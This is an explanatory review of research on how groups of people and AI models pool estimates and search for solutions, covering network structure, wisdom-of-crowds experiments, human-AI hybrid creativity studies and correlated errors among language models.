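When people talk repeatedly, they can also revise what they said before. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2015) compared two accounts of how they do this. In the Bayesian account, people follow the rules of probability and so separate new information from repeats. In the other, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, people average the opinions around them, or follow the majority if the opinions are yes or no.

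Researchers put 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, into networks of seven and gave everyone a map of the whole network. Each villager received a signal that had a five in seven chance of being right, and then guessed repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' latest guesses. A model in which people follow the majority in their neighbourhood explained 89 to 94 percent of individual guesses, while the standard Bayesian model explained 74 percent. When the researchers fitted a model that allowed a mix of both types, the best fit included no Bayesians.

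The two accounts often predict the same guess, so the gap looks smaller when whole networks are compared (86 to 88 percent against 82). The villagers also had no way to say where a guess came from. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an experiment by Möbius and others with Harvard undergraduates, which found signs that people say where their information came from when they can. A panel whose members write "I'm going by the counsellor's trial" may double count much less than these villagers did.

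Averaging opinions can still lead a large group to the truth. In the DeGroot model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' previous opinions. After many rounds everyone reaches the same opinion, which is a weighted average of the first ones. A person's influence is their weight in that final opinion. The economists Golub and Jackson worked out in 2010 when the final opinion of a large group will be close to the truth. The influence of the most influential member must shrink towards zero as the group grows, according to the summary of their result in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022). First estimates must also be centred on the truth, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

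Suppose everyone in a town, including the mayor, gives a tenth of their weight to the mayor's opinion and divides the rest equally among all residents. The mayor's influence is then just over a tenth, whether the town has a thousand residents or a million. The other residents' errors cancel out as the town grows, but a tenth of the mayor's error remains.

Dasaratha and He point out that in this model density hardly matters in large groups. Someone who listens to more people gives each of them less weight, whereas in the earlier example every extra opinion counted as extra evidence. Density does harm when people speak in turn and add up what they hear. If all twelve panel members instead give first estimates at the same time and then average them equally, no estimate gets extra weight, even though everyone sees all of them.

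### Two experiments that seem to conflict

In a 2011 study that the sceptics often cite, Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing.

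Seeing others' estimates made the students' answers much more alike without significantly reducing the group's error. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range instead of the middle, and the students became more confident. An official who consulted such a group might take the close agreement of its twelve members as a sign that they were right.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes in full a larger experiment that Becker, Brackbill and Centola published in 2017. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Those in networks of 40 estimated privately, then revised twice, each time after seeing the average of their neighbours' estimates. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of neighbours, while each centralised network had one randomly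 chosen person with far more neighbours than the rest.

Estimates converged in the decentralised networks too, with the spread falling by 43 percent. But the error of the group's mean also fell by 10 percent, and the error of its median by 12 percent. Neither error changed significantly in a control group that revised without seeing anyone else's answers. Becker's explanation is that people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less, so their estimates had more influence on the average and the others moved towards them.

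Lorenz and colleagues used a suitable kind of network, since their students were all equally connected and those who saw every estimate were in a fully connected group. Becker's simulations also predict that density makes no difference to the result. Other differences between the two studies explain more of the conflict between their findings.

One difference is that Lorenz and colleagues ran a smaller study, with groups of 12 and only 24 sets of answers for each condition. Becker's simulations, based on their data, suggest that this was too little data to detect the improvement he found. Error did fall slightly in Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich study, mostly when students saw the average.

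The skew in the first guesses also affected the result. The correct number of murders was 198 and the median guess was 170, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average up to 838. Students who saw a high average raised their estimates, which moved them towards the truth because the typical guess was too low. Lorenz and colleagues warn that this might not happen with other questions. A similar effect could have changed the median on Becker's counting questions, though he also used percentage questions, which did not have this skew.

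The two studies also emphasise different outcomes. For any set of estimates, with errors squared,

average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

If the estimates converge and the group's average is no less accurate, the individuals must on average have become more accurate. They can improve even when the group's average gets worse. Suppose the true number of false alarms is 60 per thousand pupils, and three members guess 40, 60 and 110. Their average is 70, so the group's squared error is 100, while the members' squared errors average about 967. If all three then settle on 75, both figures become 225, so the group's estimate is worse even though its members' estimates are, on average, much better.

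Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six earlier studies and found that estimates converged in 90 percent of 2,236 trials. Individuals usually became more accurate, even in many cases where the group did not. This helps people who each act on their own beliefs, but the school panel makes a single recommendation, so it should care more about the group's error.

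### Is a central member always bad?

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq and colleagues dispute that decentralised groups generally do better. They reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants, and found that which structure did better depended on people's first estimates. When those estimates were strongly skewed, groups did better with more centralised influence.

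The panel's five guesses were 5, 8, 10, 12 and 65 percent, which averaged 20. If the true rate is 10 percent, four of the five members are closer to it than the average is, so following one member at random would usually beat averaging all five. But the median would be exactly right, and using it requires no leader. When estimates are skewed, changing how the group combines them is probably safer than picking someone to follow.

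A crowd's accuracy also depends on what people see before they answer. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 2,000 people up to 1,000 questions each. Crowds did worse when people saw a running summary of all earlier answers before giving their own. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three very confident ones, made little difference. With a running summary, early answers can influence every later one, much as the first signal did in the fully connected group.

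### When the central member is an AI

Among these experiments, Becker's test of centralised networks is the closest to a panel in which everyone reads the AI's answer first. Overall, the groups' estimates did not become reliably better or worse. When the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19 percent. The central person's estimate could help without being more accurate than the group's.

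Almaatouq and colleagues write the group's final estimate as *ω* times the central member's estimate plus (1 − *ω*) times the average of everyone's. Suppose an AI is the central member of a panel, *ω* is one third, the true number of false alarms is 60 per thousand and the panel's average estimate is 66. If the AI estimates 90, the panel's final estimate is 74. If the AI estimates 40, the final estimate is about 57, which is closer to the true number than 66 was, although the AI was much further off than the panel. An AI that tends to make the same mistakes as the people around it is therefore a worse choice for the centre than its accuracy alone would suggest.

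Even a very accurate AI can have too much influence. Pilgrim and Becker show that a group can move towards its most accurate members, overshoot the truth and end up further from it than it started, because the average of everyone's estimates may be more accurate than the best member's. The self-correction in Becker's decentralised networks also depended on accurate people being less swayed by others. An agent that defends every answer with equal confidence would gain influence whether or not it was right.

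A mistake is also harder to correct when everybody receives it in the same form. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, had 600 people in groups of four estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. In some groups, a computer altered each estimate separately for each person who saw it. In others, it altered the estimate once and could show the same wrong number to several people. The alterations were at most 5 units in both cases, on a scale from 50 to 250, but groups with the shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value. People in these groups followed one another no more closely, but following did more harm because the errors no longer cancelled out. Groups of GPT agents given the same task did not show this weakness.

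None of Becker's central members was an AI, and participants didn't know that anyone was central. People might discount an AI they can see, or trust it more than they would trust a stranger. Asking for private estimates first would not prevent the pull toward a central member's answer, since Becker's participants also gave private estimates first. But the panel would have twelve estimates made before anyone read the AI's answer, and could compare their median with the panel's final estimate.

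## How constant contact narrows the search for solutions

The school panel also has to design the alert system, and it can't do that by averaging its members' views. If half want alerts to go to parents and half want them to go to a school counsellor, no design is halfway between the two. But only one member needs to find a good design, as long as the others recognise it.

When a group estimates a fact, every extra link can bring in fresh evidence. Wang, Civilini and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing*, model people who each draw balls from a box to estimate what share of the balls has each colour. If everyone passes their draws on to their neighbours, a person's expected squared error is

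(1 − Σ*p*²) / (*s*(*k* + 1)),

where *p* is the true share of each colour, *s* is the number of draws per person and *k* is the number of neighbours. In a ring of five people, everyone has two neighbours and so uses three people's draws. In a fully connected group of five, everyone uses all five people's draws, which makes the expected error 40 percent smaller. Nobody double counts, because members pass on only their own draws.

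This advantage can disappear if people lose something by sharing and imitate whichever neighbours do best. Fully connected groups then share the least, and of the 21 ways to connect five people, the ring has the lowest average error. But links can harm a search for solutions even when everyone shares everything freely.

### A low peak and a high peak

The panel has to choose who hears first and how serious a message must be to trigger an alert. Suppose the district can test any such design on old messages and score it out of 100. The score already reflects somebody's view of how bad a false alarm is.

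| | Very serious messages only | Milder signs too |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hears first | 60 | 30 |
| Counsellor hears first | 40 | 90 |

Alerts about milder signs overwhelm parents with false alarms, but a counsellor can sort through them. Sending only the most serious cases to a counsellor delays the response when speed matters most.

Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape, in which neighbouring designs differ by one change and a design's height is its score. A peak is a design that no single change improves, like the designs here that score 60 and 90. To move from the lower peak to the higher one, the panel must change both features at once or accept a worse design along the way.

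Suppose twelve members start with the three weaker designs, four on each. If they all see every score and copy the best, they all move to 60. Each then tries a single change, gets a lower score, and goes back. If they work alone instead, the eight who started at 30 or 40 can try both single changes and find 90, while the other four stay stuck at 60. If they then shared their results once, everyone would move to 90.

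Exploration means trying designs unlike the current best, and exploitation means refining or copying it. A group needs both, but constant contact favours exploitation because members can always see the current best design. The group can then settle on a design too early, which is called premature convergence. It could test every design if there were only four, but a system with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million possible versions.

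*Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) describes computer models in which a solution is a string of ones and zeros and simulated agents change one digit at a time. Lazer and Friedman concluded from one such model that when networks spread information quickly, they lose variety and end up with lower average scores.

In a 2008 experiment on people, Mason, Jones and Goldstone found that the effect of constant contact depended on how difficult the problem was. According to Hemmatian and colleagues' summary, densely connected groups did best on smooth landscapes with a single peak, because good solutions spread quickly. On more rugged landscapes with many peaks, groups did better in slower networks such as a lattice, where each person is linked only to a few near neighbours.

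### Keeping people apart for a while

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student had 72 tries at mixing three ingredients and saw how well each mixture worked. Along two paths, A and B, certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, which led to better mixtures and further ingredients. To get beyond the third step on either path, a student needed the third ingredient from both, A3 and B3.

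The students worked in groups of six. In 12 groups, everyone saw all the others' mixtures and scores after each try. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 tries students saw only their partner's results. After that, members took turns visiting another pair for three tries.

Seven of the 12 partially connected groups found both A3 and B3, and all seven then combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both. Even with so few groups, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 tries. People who had advanced along path A had to accept lower scores for a while if they started on path B, and few wanted to do that when they could copy a better remedy.

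Separation did not always work. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to follow the same path, so they had nothing to combine. Copying was also easy in the experiment. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups may forget what they have learned, so Derex and Boyd expect a moderate amount of connection to work best.

Their design changed both who saw whom and when, whereas *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) varied only the timing. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, and each person submitted a route in each of 17 rounds. The problem has many routes that small changes can't improve but that aren't the shortest. Some people saw their partners' latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

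| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with occasional contact found the best route more often than groups with constant contact (48.3 versus 33.3 percent), and the difference was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between maps and people. The difference between occasional contact and isolation (44.1 percent) was not significant, so occasional contact did not clearly beat isolation at finding the best route. The average route, however, was much better with occasional contact than in isolation, and about as good as with constant contact. The school panel will adopt only one design, so it should care more about the best solution than the average one.

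People in constant contact were more often within a few changes of the shortest route, but from there they improved their route only 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for people in occasional contact. Even the person with the best route in a group gained from occasional contact. A partner's longer route may contain a good stretch that the best route lacks, and partners who have worked alone for two rounds have more of these stretches to share.

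The benefit depended on people exploring during the breaks. In further trials, Bernstein and colleagues let people reload their own best route with one click. People then tried fewer different routes, and the success rates became almost identical, at 39.1 percent with constant contact, 39.3 percent with occasional contact and 38.1 percent with none. If the school panel closed its channel for two days but left everyone a saved copy of the leading draft, members might well spend that time polishing it.

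Contact can also help with one part of a problem while hurting another. In *Facts and Figuring* (2014), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer studied how people's search for facts and solutions was affected by clustering, the chance that two people linked to the same person are also linked to each other. Clustering made people explore more facts but fewer solutions. A plausible explanation is that people in a cluster can see which facts their neighbours already have and look for others, but they also hear the same solution from several neighbours, which makes looking for another seem less worthwhile.

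A network can have relatively few links and still be tightly clustered. If the panel split into two separate teams of six, only 30 of its 66 links would remain, but each member would still be linked to all their teammates. Each team could settle on a design early, leaving the panel with at most two to compare. The panel might do better to gather facts together and then have members draft designs alone or in pairs.

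### When better-connected groups win

Mason and Watts found the opposite in 2012. People in their experiment searched a two-dimensional map with many peaks for the most rewarding spot, and the better-connected groups did better.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflicting results to how people could move in each task. On the map, someone stuck on a low peak could jump to any other spot and might land on a higher one. In the virus task, a student far along path A could not jump to B3, because that required B1 and B2 first. This explanation fits both results, but they did not test it by running both tasks on the same groups. The panel's problem resembles the map while the designs exist only on paper, since anyone can propose a completely different one. Once the district has trained staff and signed contracts, the problem becomes more like the virus task, because changing direction means going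 back several steps.

The effect of a network also depends on what people copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), Barkoczi and Galesic show that fast, well-connected networks do better than slow ones when people copy the most frequent solution among their contacts. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude more generally from this work that groups do best when the network and the copying rule have opposite effects on how fast solutions spread. Copying the best solution in a dense network narrows the search in two ways, while copying the most frequent one in a sparse network may spread good ideas too slowly.

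In the alert example, the three starting designs have four supporters each, so none is the most common and nobody has a reason to switch. The eight members at 30 and 40 keep exploring and reach 90. Now 90 is the most common design, and the last four adopt it. Conformity does a lot of damage when a group has to bring out private information, but it helps here because it stops a single good score from ending the search. If eight members had started at 60, it would not have helped, because the other four would have copied them.

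Results also depend on when the experiment stops. If Derex and Boyd had stopped theirs after 36 tries, they would have reported that fully connected groups did better. So a panel with one afternoon to choose a design may be right to share everything from the start.

If early separation and late contact are both useful, a group could start with few links and add more. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, a 2020 study by Almaatouq and others showed that networks that gradually grow denser can outperform any fixed network, because members explore first and pool their findings later. People in that study estimated quantities and could change whom they followed, so it is only indirect evidence about searching for solutions. Bernstein and colleagues' results are more direct evidence, but their groups had only three members.

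### Networks of AI agents

Developers who connect AI agents can decide exactly which agents read which others' messages. Hemmatian and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of such networks. Shen and others found that moderately sparse networks did best, and Qian and others found that irregular networks outperformed regular ones. The result on sparse networks resembles the findings on people, but it may have a different cause. A sparse network can help because it preserves variety or because one agent's mistake reaches fewer others. If the benefit comes from limiting the spread of mistakes, better error checking might do as much good as removing links.

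It is also hard to say how sparse a "moderately sparse" network should be for a mixed group. The best density for people depended on the landscape, the copying rule and the time available, and there is little reason to expect a single best density for AI agents either. So far, experiments on mixed groups have mostly varied the members and kept the network the same.

### Writing stories together

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged contributors in a five-by-five grid. All contributors began with the same short story, in which John can't find his key and then hears his cat playing with it behind the door. In each of 25 rounds, the contributor at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. Some networks contained only people, some contained only GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from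 2024), and some contained both. The researchers did not tell the people that an AI might have written the stories they read.

A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. The AI-only networks averaged 3.57, the human-only networks 2.48 and the mixed networks 2.33. Ratings rose over the rounds in the AI-only and mixed networks but not in the human-only ones.

The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' wording overlapped. The AI-only stories were the most diverse at first but became less so as they drifted towards the same themes, with words such as "cosmic" and "celestial". People kept returning to John, the cat and the key. The mixed networks began about as low in diversity as the human-only ones, improved the most, and were the most diverse of all by the final rounds. They had no advantage in quality at this stage.

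Mixed networks did better in the larger version of the experiment, which had 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* reports that mixed networks combined high creativity with the highest diversity, while AI-only networks again started out diverse but became much less so. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, a conference paper on the work by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, adds that people became substantially more creative in mixed networks and that AI agents stayed more diverse when they worked with people.

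A mixed network could score well on diversity without anyone exploring more. If half its stories were about John's key and the other half about the cosmos, the average overlap would be low even if the stories within each half were nearly identical. The larger experiment suggests this is not the whole explanation, because people in mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people in human-only networks. But a story has no correct version, so these results don't show whether more variety leads a group to a better answer.

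### Searching for a hidden word

A guessing game can show this, because every guess gets a score. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) put 1,875 people into networks of 15 to search 20,000 nouns for the one worth the most points. They added two simple bots to some networks. Bots that combined people's guesses helped a little with the easier words.

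In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used a similar game with 503 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and earned more points for guesses closer to it in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In most conditions a new player took over every round and saw only the best guess so far, so the network was a chain. In the mixed condition, a person or an AI agent, chosen at random, played each round.

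The average best score per round was 87.8 in the mixed groups and 65.3 in the AI-only groups, on a scale where the hidden word earns about 202. The mixed groups also scored higher than the human-only groups, mainly because they improved faster, but the human-only groups had caught up by rounds nine and ten. The AI-only groups stopped improving after round five.

People who played all ten rounds alone had the most varied guesses, yet they scored lower than groups of people who passed on their best guess. When people played alone, 86 percent of the words in a game were different, compared with 58 percent in the mixed groups and 37 percent in the AI-only groups.

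The AI agents did badly because they explored too little. When the best guess so far had a low score, people often tried something unrelated. The agents in AI-only groups stayed close to that guess in 99 percent of rounds, however low its score. In one set of games where the hidden word was "compass", their guesses clustered around topics such as musical instruments. Refining a guess does little for the group if the guess is far from the target.

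The AI agents scored much better in the mixed groups than among themselves, while people scored about the same as in human-only groups. The agents probably benefited because people's guesses gave them better places to start. If the school panel's four agents draft designs before the people edit them, the people's wider search may come too late to give the agents a better start.

Li, Marjieh and colleagues also tried to improve the AI-only groups without adding people. Showing the agents every earlier guess did not raise their scores, and neither did letting them pass on written advice. Making their output more random made their words somewhat more varied but did not improve the results. A mix of Gemini and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 72.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 64.1 for GPT-5.1 alone, but still well below the groups that included people. The share of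 different words was no higher in the mix than with Gemini alone, so the gain may have come from the two models getting stuck in different places.

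## Why AI models tend to make the same mistakes

The school panel's four AI agents could run on models from four different companies instead of one. In the word-guessing game, mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 helped only modestly. A mix would help the panel estimate false alarms more if the four models erred in different directions. Experiments suggest that models from different companies often err in the same direction, even when they exchange no messages.

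### How many opinions a group really has

Suppose *n* agents each estimate the answers to many numerical questions. We first consider only errors that average to zero over those questions. The variance *v* is one agent's average squared error. The correlation *r* between two agents' errors is 0 if knowing one error doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two errors always match.

The error of the group's average is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. Squaring that sum produces *n* squares, each averaging *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) products of two different agents' errors, each averaging *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the group's average:

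(*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*) / *n*² = *v*[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*].

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero. The second term, *rv*, stays the same however many agents join.

If the agents were independent, the variance would be *v*/*n*. The effective number of independent members is the number of independent agents whose average would be as accurate as the group's. It equals *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

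| Correlation *r* | 4 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A hundred agents are therefore worth about nine independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.1, and about two if they correlate at 0.5.

The formula leaves out bias, meaning error that does not average out to zero. Averaging cannot remove a bias that every agent shares, such as a tendency to put the false-alarm rate 20 per thousand too high. Agents can share a large bias even when the correlation *r* is zero, because *r* measures only whether their errors rise and fall together around their usual level.

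*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that correlation between agents' votes multiplies the variance of the vote count by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *n* is the number of agents and *r* is the correlation between any two votes. The result also depends on how the wrong votes are distributed. If 40 percent of agents are right, the right answer gets the most votes when the rest split evenly among six wrong answers, but loses when they all pick the same one.

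### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of how similar their errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71.

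When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so picking among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random picking.

Errors matched more often between models from the same developer, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Errors also matched more often between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. This complicates choosing agents for a panel, since the best individual models are also more likely to duplicate each other's errors.

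Shared mistakes also make it less reliable to have one agent check another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the real answer key, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own.

A third is probably too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used a different baseline when they tested three models on questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases, compared with 26 to 27 percent when the researchers randomly paired answers to different questions. A general habit, such as favouring option B, can't explain that difference, but tempting wrong options could, and they are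 one way that models come to share mistakes.

Faulty answer keys are a bigger problem for these measures, because two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that such faults survive in widely used tests and get copied into newer ones. They could exaggerate the link between accuracy and shared mistakes, because they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. If 3 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, they account for about 3 of 33 apparent mistakes for a model that really misses 30 questions, and about 3 of 8 for one that really misses 5.

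### Where the shared mistakes come from

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, cites earlier work that attributes shared mistakes to shared training data, similar architectures, similar methods of alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and similar prompts. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues showed that models with the same developer or base architecture are more likely to make the same mistakes, but they did not isolate which aspects of a developer matter.

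*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Some of the questions that nearly every model missed were about a 2014 resolution whose text the models did not have, and one was about a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Models also tended to miss questions where the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they preferred a specific option that sounded plausible. At least one question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

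Missing information is probably the most relevant of these causes for the school panel. If none of the four agents has read the report on the neighbouring district's trial, all four will estimate the false-alarm rate without it, even if different companies made them. Giving them the report would improve their estimate more than adding a fifth agent.

### Voting and averaging across models

On the Colombian questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent.

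Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but that depends on what the vote is compared with. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent, and the vote beat 11 of them, so a user who did not know which model was best would have done well to use the majority answer. Each model's vote also counted equally, so the weaker models would have pulled the majority's score below the best model's even if the models' errors had been less alike.

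At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group had the knowledge but voting could not extract it. But even if 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The real models were clearly not guessing, but the presence of a right answer among 15 is weak evidence that any procedure could find it.

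In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. At the same correlation, the school panel's four agents would be worth about 1.8.

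The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimates that a majority of nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one sentence pair in eleven. But an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most people did not choose.

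Averaging has a better chance of working on numerical estimates, since a guess that is too high can offset one that is too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of something nobody can easily look up, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. Fifteen models answered 529 such questions, about 350 times each. The models were small, anyone can download them, and they answered without a long reasoning step.

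The typical error of teams of 30 copies of one model was only 1.7 percent smaller than that of a single answer. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent members. The errors of answers from two different models correlated at 0.59, which would make 30 different models equivalent to about 1.7 independent members.

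The copies did not influence each other. Their answers to any one question varied independently around a number that was itself wrong, often by a factor of more than a hundred. A correlation across many questions can therefore look like a bias on each single question, too high on one and too low on another. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause either, since removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the average error that the models shared by only about 5 percent.

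Making the answers more random did not solve the problem, since variety helps only if it moves the centre of the answers closer to the truth. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the models' sampling temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, the answers spread out about four times as much, but the team's error changed by roughly 1 percent at most.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy produced 6.6 percent less error than using teams made of copies of each. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

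### Similar answers to open questions

The panel's agents may suggest very similar designs for the alert system, even though there is no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how close in meaning the answers were, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

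In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared time to a river. They suggest the answers may be similar because developers share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote, but they did not test either explanation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72. So two models' answers can score 0.71 without expressing the same idea.

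This objection does not account for the whole effect. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers about time compared it to a river. But there is no comparison with people, who have also used this metaphor since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

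When they told models to avoid the metaphor that most models would produce, or to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, excluding answers they could not classify. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

Open-ended answers might also help someone choose models that make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to requests like those Jiang and colleagues used. They measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair because the program can reuse patterns from one in the other. They adjusted for the length of the answers and the text characters in them, so that the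 measure reflected how each model structures its answers.

Pairs of models that differed more on this measure of structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten tests. After allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the association was modest, averaging −0.22 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. It weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once they allowed for differences in structure. Two agents that phrase their proposals in similar ways may therefore be more likely to share mistakes than two that reach similar conclusions but phrase them differently.

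Choosing models for their differences produced a small practical gain. Groups of five models chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. The school district has no answer key, but it could still use this method because the method does not require one.

### What learned weights can recover

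If the district had an answer key for past questions, it could use the key to learn how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried this with 15 models and 254 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Douven set the weights using 160 older questions, then tested them on 94 questions whose outcomes came too late to be in the models' training data.

Douven scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower scores are better. A plain average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313. Combining the forecasts with a simple weighted formula scored 0.241, and combining them with a small neural network scored 0.264. Both methods beat every individual model, which is the best evidence here that a group of models can do better than its best member.

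However, answering "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the neural network and all 15 models and only slightly worse than the weighted formula. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. The weights also captured some real information. Given one statement that came true and one that did not, the formula gave the true one a higher probability 63 percent of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

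The weights had little to do with how accurate each model was. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, and nine of the 15 got negative ones. A negative weight can make a less accurate model useful if it makes the same errors as another model, only larger. Suppose model B's error is always twice model A's. When the true number of false alarms is 60, A estimates 70 and B estimates 80. When it is 30, A estimates 25 and B estimates 20. Doubling A's estimate and subtracting B's gives the right number both times.

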